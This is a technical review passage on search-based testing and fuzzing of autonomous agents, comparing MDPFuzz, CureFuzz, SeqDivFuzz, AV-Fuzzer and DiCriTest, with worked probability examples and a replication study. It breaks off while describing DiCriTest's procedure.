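*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) lists narrow strips as a third failure pattern, in addition to the blocks and isolated points that Lin and colleagues found. A small numerical example with two blocks illustrates the repetition trap.

Suppose a scenario has two parameters, each between 0 and 1, so the parameter space is a unit square. The agent fails inside circle A, which has a radius of 0.05 and its centre at (0.25, 0.25), and inside circle B, which has a radius of 0.02 and its centre at (0.75, 0.75). Each mutation moves the scenario by 0.02 in a random direction.

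A uniform random draw lands in A with probability π × 0.05² = 0.00785, or once in 127 runs. It lands in B with probability π × 0.02² = 0.00126, or about once in 800 runs.

Suppose that a greedy search has reached A and keeps a mutated scenario only if the agent still fails. The edges of the circles are 0.707 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.637 apart. Reaching B would take at least 32 steps in a straight line, nearly all of them through scenarios that the agent passes. The search rejects the first of these, so it never reaches B. If the step length varied, with each coordinate changing by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single mutation could cross the gap, but the chance of this is below 1 in 10²²⁰.

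About three quarters of the mutations made inside A stay inside A, so 10,000 further runs of the greedy search produce about 7,500 failures, all in A. Ten thousand uniform draws produce about 91 failures, roughly 80 times fewer, but about 13 of them are in B, the other failure region, which the greedy search misses.

### Ten parameters and effective dimension

With ten parameters, the square becomes a ten-dimensional cube and the circles become balls. A ball of radius r has volume π⁵r¹⁰/120. For r = 0.02 this is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a random tester would need 3.8 × 10¹⁶ runs on average to hit B once. At one second a run, that is 1.2 billion years. A random run is also about 9,500 times as likely to hit A as B in the cube, compared with about six times in the square, so nearly all of the few failures that a random search might find would be of the more common kind.

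This calculation assumes that all ten parameters matter. If failure depends on only two of them, B spans the cube's full width in the other eight directions. Its volume is then 0.00126 × 1⁸, and a random draw still hits it about once in 800 runs. The effective dimension is the number of parameters, or of independent combinations of parameters, on which failure depends. It affects the difficulty of finding a failure by random draws far more than the total number of parameters does.

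| Parameters that matter, out of ten | Average random runs to hit B | At one second a run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 5 | 59 million | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 billion years |

The effective dimension of a real test is often well below the parameter count. A CARLA scenario has 406 parameters, but a crash may depend on only two or three nearby vehicles. The tester rarely knows in advance which parameters matter, and different failures may depend on different ones. After finding a failure, the tester can change one parameter at a time and see whether the agent still fails. Parameters that make no difference are probably irrelevant to that failure, although this check misses parameters that matter only in combination.

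A good score greatly reduces the number of runs a search needs in high dimensions. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest failure region, so that it improves steadily as the search approaches. With steps of 0.02, a greedy search starting at a random point needs around 50 runs to reach a failure in two dimensions and around 500 in ten. The very large numbers in the table apply to searches that get no guidance until they land inside a failure region, and to any part of the space where the score is flat.

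### Ways out and their costs

The simplest remedy is to restart from a new random scenario. In the square, with distance to the nearest region as the score, slightly under half of all starting points lead a greedy search to B. A couple of restarts should be enough, for a total of a little over 100 runs, compared with 800 for uniform sampling. But if only 1% of starting points led to B, the search would need about 100 restarts and 5,000 runs, far more than uniform sampling. Restarting also discards the information gathered so far, and new searches tend to end up in the largest basins again.

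Running several searches side by side has the same effect. Sudholt describes a version of the TwoMax search in which each new string competes only with its own parent, so the strings in the pool climb independently. With ten strings, the search finds both peaks with probability 1 − 2⁻⁹, or 99.8%, but it has to make ten separate climbs.

When to restart also matters. Some versions of CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, restart when the search converges, and one uses a larger batch of candidates with each restart. Chu and colleagues instead move the search to distant scenarios when the recent failure rate falls below a threshold.

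Restarts added little in *TESTNAV* (2026), which searched for settings that damage a system's performance while changing its inputs as little as possible. The study scored each method on how quickly it found the best trade-offs between these two goals (higher is better). Where the range of best trade-offs was broad, greedy search with restarts scored 0.557, random search scored 0.510, and a method that deliberately kept varied trade-offs in its pool scored 0.704.

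Longer steps can help a search escape a local optimum. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) studied bit strings where the search must flip exactly m particular bits at once to escape. The usual mutation flips one bit on average. Flipping m on average makes the escape far quicker, but it makes the one-bit flips that produce ordinary improvements rare. With m = 8, they fall from about 37% of mutations to about 0.3%. Even a small error in choosing the step size greatly slows the search, and a tester does not know m beforehand. The researchers therefore drew the mutation rate at random from a heavy-tailed distribution, which mostly gives small steps and occasionally very long ones. For m = 8, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual mutation on every string length they tried.

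Another option is to lengthen the steps only after the search has stopped improving. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this with steps drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, because stagnation detection alone can take too long to switch to longer steps.

Long steps are less useful when the next failure region is far away. In the square, a jump from the centre of A with a random direction and a random length between 0 and 1 hits B about once in 3,500 tries, which is worse than drawing a fresh scenario. With more dimensions, a jump is even less likely to land in B. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* cites earlier work suggesting that heavy-tailed steps help only if the long moves take place in a low-dimensional subspace that contains the good solutions, which is another reason to find out which parameters matter.

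A search can also accept a worse scenario for a time. The Metropolis algorithm always accepts a change that is at least as good, and accepts one that is worse by δ with probability

e^(−δ/T),

where T is called the temperature. Simulated annealing starts with a high temperature and lowers it, so that the search wanders at first and becomes greedy later. In the square, a search leaving A must let its score worsen by about 0.32 before it comes closer to B than to A. With T = 0.02, it accepts a step that worsens the score by 0.02 only 37% of the time. Even if 16 mutations in a row pointed straight at B, the chance of accepting them all would be about 1 in 9 million. With T = 0.1 the chance rises to 4%, but the search then accepts 82% of the steps that lead directly away from a failure, so it hardly concentrates on failures at all.

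Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, tested this idea on a problem that seems ideal for it. The score rises steadily, drops once, then rises again to the best solution, so the search needs to accept only one bad step. They proved that even with the best possible temperature, the Metropolis algorithm is slower on most versions of the problem than a greedy search that sometimes flips several bits at once. After stepping down, the Metropolis search tends to go back up to the point it just left. Metropolis is much faster than greedy search on some other problems researchers have constructed, so the result does not rule the method out for testing.

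The most direct remedy for the repetition trap is to penalise regions the search has already found. Fitness sharing lowers the scores of scenarios that resemble one another, and clearing gives the minimum score to all but the best few in each neighbourhood. The survey by Corso and colleagues also mentions adding a coverage term to the criticality score. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) reports earlier proofs that fitness sharing finds both TwoMax peaks efficiently with a pool of three strings but not two. The corresponding proof for clearing requires a pool of at least n² strings of n bits each, or 900 strings of 30 bits.

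Both proofs rely on a well-chosen radius for deciding which strings are similar, and a tester must usually guess it. In the square, a penalty within 0.03 of each known failure would at first move the search to another part of A, while a penalty within 0.8 would keep it from finding B. Irrelevant parameters also add distance between scenarios that fail in the same way. If only two of ten parameters matter, two scenarios that match on those two and have random values for the other eight are typically about 1.15 apart, so even a penalty within 0.8 would usually miss the repeated failure. Measuring similarity by the agent's behaviour avoids this problem if the behaviour measure ignores the irrelevant differences.

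### Misleading objectives and the search for novelty

None of these remedies corrects a score that leads the search away from the failure. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried ignoring the objective. They searched for neural networks that could steer a simulated robot through mazes to a goal within a fixed time. The conventional search scored each network by how close to the goal the robot finished. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could get a good score by driving into one and staying there.

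Novelty search replaced that score with the distance between a robot's behaviour and earlier behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μ₁, …, μ_k are the k most similar behaviours in the current pool and in an archive of past discoveries. The behaviour was simply the robot's final position. A robot that stopped in an unvisited corner scored well even if the corner was far from the goal. The program checked whether each robot had reached the goal, but used this only to decide when to stop. As a control, a third search chose networks at random for further mutation.

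| Maze | Runs solved by distance to goal | Runs solved by novelty | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

(Later, the paper reports 4 solved runs for distance to goal in the hard maze.) Rewarding progress towards the goal was therefore no better there than choosing at random. In the medium maze, both methods succeeded in every run, but novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the conventional search.

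The choice of behaviour measure affected novelty search, but less than one might expect. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once, novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant slowdown. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long. When they used distance from the goal as the behaviour, it did much worse and solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal.

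Removing the outer walls exposed the main weakness of novelty search. Robots could drive into the empty space outside, and every new stopping place there counted as a discovery. The difference between 5 and 2 solved runs out of 100 was not significant. A tester could have the same problem if they measured novelty using features unrelated to safety, such as where a car parks.

Lehman and Stanley searched for a controller that succeeds, whereas a tester searches for a scenario in which a controller fails, so their solve rates may not apply to testing. Novelty search could also be too slow. It took 35,109 evaluations on average when it solved the hard maze. At 12 seconds a run in CARLA, that many evaluations would take almost five days, and Chu and colleagues allowed only 600 runs for each driving agent.

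Testers can combine novelty with the original score. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) did this in a tool that evolves neural networks to play and test computer games. In one game, a wall stood between the player and the door to the next level. The original tool got past the wall in 7 of 10 runs, and the version with novelty got past it in all 10. The average share of the program's code that the tests ran rose only modestly, from 79.5% to 82.7% in that game and from 45.8% to 48.0% in a second game, where menus gave the search little guidance.

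## Changing known scenarios and rewarding new behaviour

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a method for testing ordinary software. A fuzzer starts with valid inputs to a program, called seeds. It makes small random changes to them, such as flipping a few bits, and runs the program on the results to see whether it crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program run on each input, and keep a changed input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. They spend more time on seeds with high "energy", an estimate of how much the fuzzer is likely to discover by changing a seed again.

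The same loop works for an agent if the tester treats the starting state as the input. Code coverage doesn't help, though, because a neural network performs much the same calculation whatever its input. Pang and colleagues therefore built MDPFuzz around two other measures: how unfamiliar the agent's trajectory is and how strongly the agent reacts to small changes. MDPFuzz has become a standard baseline, and Chu and colleagues compared DiCriTest against it. But a replication found that MDPFuzz usually works at least as well without the measure of unfamiliarity.

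### The MDPFuzz loop

A campaign with MDPFuzz has these steps:

1. Draw random valid starting states for two hours, run the agent from each, and store them in a seed pool with their total rewards.
2. Run the agent again from a slightly altered copy of each stored state, to estimate the state's sensitivity.
3. Pick a stored state at random, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate it. In CARLA, this means adding normally distributed noise to the vehicles' starting positions. In BipedalWalker, it means adding small random integers to the codes for the types of ground.
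5. Check that the new state is valid, and run the agent from it.
6. If the agent fails, record the scenario as a failure. If it passes, add the scenario to the pool when its total reward is lower than its parent's or when its trajectory is new, and estimate its sensitivity. Discard all other scenarios.
7. Return to step 3 until twelve hours have passed.

For a starting state x with total reward r(x), and a small random change δ, the sensitivity is

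E(x) = |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / ‖δ‖.

Suppose the drone passes the intruder at 510 feet in one stored encounter, for a total reward of 40. A change of size 2 brings the aircraft within 480 feet, and the reward drops to −60. The sensitivity is 100/2 = 50. In another encounter the aircraft pass miles apart, and the same change lowers the reward from 40 to 39, so the sensitivity is 0.5. MDPFuzz is 100 times as likely to pick the first encounter. The formula therefore concentrates the search on scenarios just outside a failure region, where a small change can alter the outcome.

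Measuring sensitivity takes an extra run for every scenario in the pool, and the result depends on a single random change, which may point away from a nearby failure. In CARLA, where traffic turns at random, two runs from the same state can earn different rewards, so part of the measured sensitivity is due to chance. If all passing runs earn the same reward, as in Cart Pole, most stored scenarios have a sensitivity of zero and the search never picks them. This may help explain why Lin and colleagues found MDPFuzz slower than random testing on that task.

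In step 6, the reward condition is greedy because it admits only scenarios that are worse for the agent than their parents. The novelty condition also admits safer scenarios if the agent does something unfamiliar in them. The search can therefore move on from a near miss by passing through the wide misses that surround it.

The novelty condition offers less protection against repetition because it only decides which passing scenarios enter the pool. It doesn't affect which scenario is then picked from the pool, and MDPFuzz records every crash, even if it resembles earlier ones. In the published pseudocode, a scenario's sensitivity also stays the same however often the search has used it. The encounter at 510 feet can therefore keep producing near copies of one collision throughout the campaign.

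### Scoring how new a trajectory is

The obvious way to tell whether a trajectory is new is to measure its distance from every stored one. Pang and colleagues timed this for a CARLA agent and found that checking one trajectory took 5 seconds with 100 stored, 54 seconds with 1,000, and 157 seconds with 3,000, which is about 13 times as long as running the test itself.

MDPFuzz is one of the tools that instead fit a probability density to past trajectories and look for improbable ones. A density over whole trajectories would be hopeless to fit directly, since a run of 100 states with 17 numbers each has 1,700 variables. The Markov property makes the problem much smaller. By the rules of probability, the density of a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1} is the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each later state given everything before it. In a Markov process only the latest state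 matters, so

p(s₀, …, s_{M−1}) = p(s₀) · Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t = 0 to M − 2.

The right-hand side needs only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of neighbouring states. In the CARLA example these have 17 and 34 variables, however long the run is.

The tool estimates each of the two with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions:

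p(s) = Σₖ φₖ N(s; μₖ, Σₖ), for k = 1 to K.

Here φₖ is the weight of the k-th bell, μₖ is its centre and the matrix Σₖ sets its width in each direction. Pang and colleagues used ten bells. The standard way to fit a mixture goes through all the data again each time, so they used an incremental version that updates a few running totals after each new trajectory and then discards the trajectory.

The time a check takes therefore doesn't depend on the size of the pool. In the CARLA example, a check took 0.25 seconds with either 100 or 3,000 stored trajectories. Longer runs do take longer to check, because the formula needs about two density calculations per step, or around 200 for a run of 100 states.

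A trajectory counts as new if its density is below a threshold, which Pang and colleagues set at 0.01. In their illustration, a trajectory with a density of 0.008 enters the pool and the tool updates both mixtures. Its density is then 0.048, so later trajectories like it no longer count as new and enter the pool only if they lower the reward.

The threshold has limited meaning because a density, unlike a probability, can be far above 1, and the formula multiplies many ratios. The product of 99 ratios is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and about 12,500 if each is 1.1. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were either close to zero or extremely large, so the score works more like a yes-or-no label than a graded measure of novelty.

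### What the first experiments found

Pang and colleagues tested five agents in twelve-hour campaigns and repeated each campaign three times. The averages were:

| Agent | Mutated scenarios run | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.84 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
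| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

The number of crashes varied little between repetitions, with standard deviations of 5 to 13. In one CARLA crash, the tested car starts from rest, speeds up without steering and hits a fence five seconds later.

These counts don't show how much the guidance helped, because Pang and colleagues ran no purely random campaign for comparison. They do report that the two hours of random sampling for the first CARLA agent produced only one crash. MDPFuzz generated about 290 scenarios an hour for that agent, so the sampling probably covered a few hundred. The crash rate of 47 in 1,000 with guidance is much higher than one in a few hundred.

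The researchers also used the crashes MDPFuzz found to repair the ACAS Xu networks. They hand-labelled the frames before each crash with the action that would have avoided it, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary frames and continued training. A new twelve-hour campaign found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before the repair. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary starting states hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. However, MDPFuzz both found the crashes used for training and tested the repaired networks, so the drop in crashes may overstate the gain against failures that MDPFuzz tends to miss.

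Pang and colleagues tested the effect of novelty with an ablation, comparing the full system with a version that lacked the novelty condition. Both started from the same seed pool. The full version found more crashes on all five agents. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes in the first four hours. The version without novelty then found hardly any more and soon stopped, because it had run out of seeds that could lower the reward further. The full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

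This looks like a typical case of a greedy search stuck at a local optimum. However, the published pseudocode never removes a scenario from the pool, so a search that followed it could become unproductive but could not run out of seeds. The program used in the experiment must have differed from the published procedure, at least for ACAS Xu.

Pang and colleagues also plotted the trajectories that each version covered in CARLA, and the full version covered a visibly larger area. They drew the plot from the same kind of mixture model that guided the full version. The plot therefore shows that the search increased the spread it was designed to increase, but a wider spread by this measure does not necessarily mean more varied crashes.

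### A replication with the opposite result

Mazouni and Gotlieb's team set out to check the ablation. They first ran the original program and then wrote their own from the published description. When they read the original code, they found several faults:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the test ran, so the pool filled up with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished the task. Mutating those states tends to produce very short runs.
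- Also in Coop Navi, the program computed a slightly altered state for the sensitivity estimate and then did not use it. With the other fault repaired, it would have run the same state twice and every sensitivity would have been zero.
- In BipedalWalker, a programmer had switched off the check that a mutated scenario differs from its parent. About 20% of mutations changed nothing.

The code also departed from the paper's formulas. It capped each ratio in the density at 1, so a trajectory could never become more probable as it went on. It updated one mixture with only the first state of each trajectory and the other with a tenth of the states, rather than using whole trajectories.

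The version without novelty guidance was missing for every task except BipedalWalker. The BipedalWalker version still calculated the densities but didn't use them, which slowed it down needlessly.

When asked about this by email, Pang and colleagues defended the partial updates as a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and said the mixtures were not powerful enough for long sequences. They confirmed the paper's settings (ten bells, with a threshold and an update weight of 0.01) and said they had later changed the values in the code for testing and debugging. To recreate the missing versions, they suggested editing the condition that decides which scenarios enter the pool. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original ablation was run this way. If so, the version without novelty would have spent hours computing densities it never used.

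They repaired the faults, wrote versions that actually skipped the density calculation, and repeated the experiment with the original time limit for each task except CARLA, where they doubled it. The version without novelty found more failures on three of the four tasks. Only the CARLA result matched the original. With the faults left in, the Coop Navi result matched too, which suggests that the faults were present during the original evaluation.

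Speed explains part of the reversal. On the three tasks outside CARLA, the version without novelty ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. But it was also ahead from the start.

The team's own program allowed a fairer comparison, because each method had the same number of tests instead of the same number of hours. It followed the published formulas strictly, without the cap or the partial updates. The team's three extra tasks were Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi. In Taxi, an agent drives around an 18-by-13 grid, picking up passengers and dropping them off, and fails if it collides or attempts an impossible action. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, of which the two fuzzers used 1,000 to fill the seed pool. The team repeated every campaign five times, or three times for CARLA.

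| Task | Pang and colleagues' ablation | Original code, repaired | New program, 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | More failures with novelty | More without | 175% more without |
| CARLA | More with novelty | More with novelty | 33% more without |
| Coop Navi | More with novelty | More without | At least as many without |
| BipedalWalker | More with novelty | More without | At least as many without |
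| Cart Pole, Taxi | Not tested | Not tested | At least as many without |
| Lunar Lander | Not tested | Not tested | No difference |

The original ablation and the replication disagree most on ACAS Xu. In the original, the search without novelty stalled after four hours. In the replication, it found about 175% more failures than the full version, but this is only a rough estimate because the results without novelty varied a great deal between repetitions.

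In the team's two CARLA experiments, novelty helped in the original program but hurt in the new one. An obvious possible explanation is that the new program left out the cap and the partial updates. If so, these undocumented shortcuts made the novelty score work better than the published formula, at least in CARLA. Nobody has tested this, and chance could also explain a 33% difference over three repetitions in a simulator with random traffic.

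The replication supports the basic idea of mutating sensitive scenarios and keeping those with lower rewards, since both fuzzers beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander. The team expected a tie with random testing only if failures were spread evenly over the starting conditions, so they tested the landing agent from four million evenly spaced starting forces. The failures were unevenly spread and especially dense in one corner, so a guided search should have had an advantage. The low rewards that some safe landings earn may explain why it did not.

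Poorly chosen settings could also have hurt the novelty score's results. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then 20 combinations of the update weight and the number of bell curves in the mixture (6 to 14). Changing the threshold a hundredfold made almost no difference, as one would expect if most densities are close to zero or infinity. Fewer curves combined with smaller update weights did slightly better on some tasks, but no combination was best overall or justified the extra calculation.

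On every task but CARLA, computing densities made the full version take more than twice as long as the version without novelty to run the same tests. In CARLA, each run is so slow that the extra time hardly matters.

The replication mainly measured the number of failures, although a novelty score is also supposed to make them more varied. The team also plotted each method's failures in two dimensions. On four of the seven tasks, the failures were spread similarly across methods, and on ACAS Xu each method seemed to find some failures of its own. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a wide range of failures, while both fuzzers' failures were concentrated in a few clusters. These plots show no clear gain in variety from the novelty score, but a two-dimensional plot of scenarios with up to 406 parameters can easily hide one. Counting trajectory clusters with and without the novelty condition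 would be a better test.

Mazouni and Gotlieb advise testers to drop the density score and use the simpler fuzzer. They don't extend that advice to every kind of novelty guidance, which they say needs further research. Giamattei, Biagiola and Pietrantuono (2024) report a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning For Online Testing Of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They repeated a study in which a test generator trained by reinforcement learning had beaten random search, and found that it no longer did once they removed a confounding factor.

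### CureFuzz and the prediction error of a network

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* keeps the general loop of MDPFuzz but replaces the density with a cheaper score. Its tool, CureFuzz, uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P learns to imitate T on the states that the agent visits. The novelty of a state s is the prediction error

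e(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

and the novelty of a trajectory is the average over its states.

The predictor P learns to match the outputs of the target T, which have no meaning in themselves. It doesn't forecast what the agent will do. P matches T well only on states like those it was trained on. If the drone has met hundreds of intruders from the left, P has learned T's outputs for such states and the error is small. The first intruder from behind produces states unlike most of P's training data, so the error is large. After each run, the tool trains P on the new states, and the error for similar states falls. The idea comes from random network distillation, a technique that encourages reinforcement-learning agents to explore.

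CureFuzz also uses novelty when it picks a scenario, which MDPFuzz does not. The energy of a stored scenario is

E(x) = e^(−αr) + e^(βn) + γd,

where r is the total reward and n is the novelty of the trajectory. To find d, the tool runs a slightly altered copy of the scenario and measures how far apart the two runs end. The weights α, β and γ set the balance. A scenario gets more attention if the agent did badly in it, if its trajectory was unfamiliar, or if small changes lead to very different endings. Because reward and novelty enter as exponentials, a modest change in α or β can let one of them swamp everything else.

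The score takes very little time to compute. The tool's own calculations took 0.005 to 0.011 seconds per test, compared with 0.03 to 0.99 seconds for MDPFuzz. In CARLA, saving almost a second makes little difference because each test takes 12 seconds or more. On ACAS Xu, the tool saves 0.23 seconds on a test that takes about 0.3 seconds in all, which would let the tester run several times as many tests.

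The developers repeated Pang and colleagues' twelve-hour campaigns on the same five agents, five times each, and also ran CureFuzz without its novelty score.

| Agent | Crashes found by MDPFuzz | By CureFuzz | By CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 181 | 53 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 85 | 29 |
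| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 | 367 |

The measure of variety was the number of grid cells that contained a crash. With 100 intervals per parameter, the crashes that CureFuzz found for the first CARLA agent occupied 89 cells, and those that MDPFuzz found occupied 30. Much of this difference arose because CureFuzz found more crashes. Its crashes were only slightly more spread out, with 30 occupied cells per 100 crashes compared with 25 for MDPFuzz. On BipedalWalker, every crash counted as distinct for both tools, so the measure was the same as the number of crashes.

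The choice of baselines weakens these results. The developers ran MDPFuzz from the code released by Pang and colleagues, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the faults in Coop Navi and BipedalWalker. The largest gain in the table, from 126 to 658, is on one of those two tasks. The experiments also left out random testing and, more importantly, MDPFuzz without its density score, which might have beaten full MDPFuzz by a similar margin.

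The last column is hard to reconcile with the replication. Without its novelty score, CureFuzz is a fuzzer guided by reward and by sensitivity to small changes, much like the version of MDPFuzz that Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend. Yet it found fewer crashes than the full MDPFuzz on four of the five agents, and only a quarter as many on ACAS Xu. The two stripped-down tools calculate energy differently. They may also keep seeds for different lengths of time, which mattered in a later comparison.

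### SeqDivFuzz and stopping early

SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to save simulator time by stopping runs that are turning out like ones the tester has already seen. Before the campaign, the tester trains a Siamese network, which passes two sequences of states through identical copies of one network and estimates how similar they are. At fixed checkpoints during each run, the tool compares the states so far with a sample of reference sequences. A vote over these comparisons determines whether the run continues.

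If the tool stops half of all runs after 30% of their length, the average run takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of its normal time. The same total time then allows 54% more runs, before counting the time spent on comparisons. A comparison that takes a fraction of a second adds little to a 12-second run, but if a run takes only a tenth of a second, the comparison can easily take longer than the time it saves.

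Early stopping can also miss failures. Two encounters may look the same for the first minute, until the controller turns the wrong way in one of them. A tool that stops that encounter after 30 seconds misses the collision. The method suits agents whose failures are already recognisable early in the run.

### The successors in an independent comparison

The six-tool comparison by Kang and colleagues, which used the developers' own code where available, is the closest there is to an independent check of either successor. In that comparison, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found far fewer crashes on BipedalWalker than random testing did. The number of tests and the share that ended in a crash help explain why.

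| Tool | BipedalWalker: tests run | Share crashing | CARLA: tests run | Share crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 1.8% | 2,377 | 6.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 3.3% | 1,909 | 15.2% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1.1% | 2,217 | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 1.3% | 2,067 | 3.8% |

SeqDivFuzz ran one test on BipedalWalker for every 60 that random testing ran, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the time it spends calculating diversity. Even in CARLA, where runs are slow, it completed fewer tests than random testing. On both tasks, tests chosen by CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz were less likely to end in a crash than randomly chosen ones. On Mountain Car, the third task, both methods found slightly more failures per test than random testing (1.2% compared with 0.9%) but ran far fewer tests. The CARLA figures are unstable because the number of crashes varied between repetitions by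 42% of the average for CureFuzz and 67% for SeqDivFuzz.

Both successors, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, also stopped searching early because they discard seeds aggressively, whereas MDPFuzz lets its seed pool grow. They ran out of seeds within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight on BipedalWalker. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 scenarios and found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five repetitions, so the program seems to retire each seed after one crash. That rule would prevent one seed from producing repeated copies of a failure, but it would also cap the total, so we can infer little from the count about how many crashes the novelty score could have found.

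The developers mainly promised variety, and the evidence for it is mixed. In CARLA, the crashes each successor found formed several times as many trajectory clusters as MDPFuzz's, but random testing came close to both without a novelty score. Across the three tasks together, Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scenario variety between the six tools. In trajectory variety, random testing ranked in the top group, and CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and MDPFuzz ranked below it.

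The comparison also gives less support to Pang and colleagues' original idea than MDPFuzz's high crash counts suggest. Kang and colleagues cite the replication's finding that simpler rules often work better as their reason for using an "updated version" of MDPFuzz, but they don't say whether that version still calculates densities. MDPFuzz had only two trajectory clusters in CARLA, so either the density calculation failed to prevent repetition or the updated version had no defence against it.

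None of this is a replication of CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz of the kind Mazouni and Gotlieb carried out. Kang and colleagues left out ACAS Xu and Coop Navi, used a different driving agent, and did not repeat CureFuzz's ablation. They counted only crashes that a second agent could avoid. The test budgets were also very different. In twelve hours on BipedalWalker, their version of MDPFuzz ran 54 times as many tests as Pang and colleagues' version, and skipping the density calculation could not account for such a large difference. To find out whether prediction error works where density failed, someone would still have to rerun CureFuzz on the original agents, with and without its novelty score, using the same number of tests each time.

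## Switching between local perturbation and global exploration

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz make each new scenario by slightly changing a stored one. Their novelty scores affect which scenarios they store or pick, but each change is still small. Other tools can also restart the search far from the current area. The timing of a restart is difficult because leaving an area too early misses failures close to those already found, while staying too long keeps producing the same failure.

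### Near misses and restarts in AV-Fuzzer

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool controls the other vehicles on the road, and a scenario is the list of everything those vehicles do in one drive, such as speeding up or changing lanes. The criticality score is the lowest value, at any point in the run, of

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

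where d_safe is the distance the tested car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. A car that has 30 metres of clear road and needs 35 metres to stop has δ = −5.

A genetic algorithm searches for scenarios with a low δ, and two events interrupt it:

- After a near miss, the tool pauses the main search and fills a separate pool with copies of that scenario. It mutates them for five generations at twice the usual rate, then resumes the main search.
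- When the score is no better than its average over the last five generations, the tool restarts. It generates 1,000 random candidates and keeps those in which the vehicles' planned paths differ most from the paths in all earlier scenarios. Comparing planned paths requires no simulation.

Each run took 3.6 minutes, so ten hours allowed about 170 runs. In ten hours on a motorway and ten on a city road, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations, compared with five for a test generator trained by reinforcement learning and one for random testing. Li and colleagues sorted the violations by cause into five types. In one type, another vehicle overtakes and cuts in, and the tested car brakes too late and hits it from behind. Even with 200 hours each, the learned generator found two of the five types and random testing found one.

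Running AV-Fuzzer for a further 180 hours produced 46 more violations, all of the same five types. The team took this as a sign of saturation, but the restarts may have kept leading to the same large basins, in which case the search would miss rarer types however long it ran. The team credits the local search around near misses with shortening the average time to a violation by a factor of about 1.8. It is harder to tell how much the restarts contributed, because neither rival tool was AV-Fuzzer with only the restarts removed.

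### How DiCriTest chooses a scenario

DiCriTest reuses much of MDPFuzz, including the seed pool, the sensitivity estimate and the density score for trajectories. Chu and colleagues added a map of the parameter space and a rule for leaving an area. A campaign works like this:

1. Divide each parameter's range into equal intervals, which cuts the parameter space into cells. Two parameters with five and four intervals give 20 cells.
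2. Draw between 100 and 2,000 starting scenarios uniformly at random, run the agent in each and store them in the pool.
3. For each cell S, keep count of the tests D(S) and the failures F(S). The ratio K(S) = F(S)/D(S) is the cell's criticality.
4. Before each new test, compute the recent failure rate R = N/W, where N is the number of failures in the last W tests.
5. If R is at least the threshold θ, use local mode. Pick a stored scenario with high sensitivity and change it slightly.
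6. If R is below θ, use global mode. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below a setting α, pick an untested cell next to one of the most critical cells. Otherwise pick any untested cell. Then create a scenario inside the chosen cell.
7. Run the agent. Record the scenario if the agent fails. If it passes, add the scenario to the pool when its score is lower than its parent's or its trajectory is improbable under the density model.

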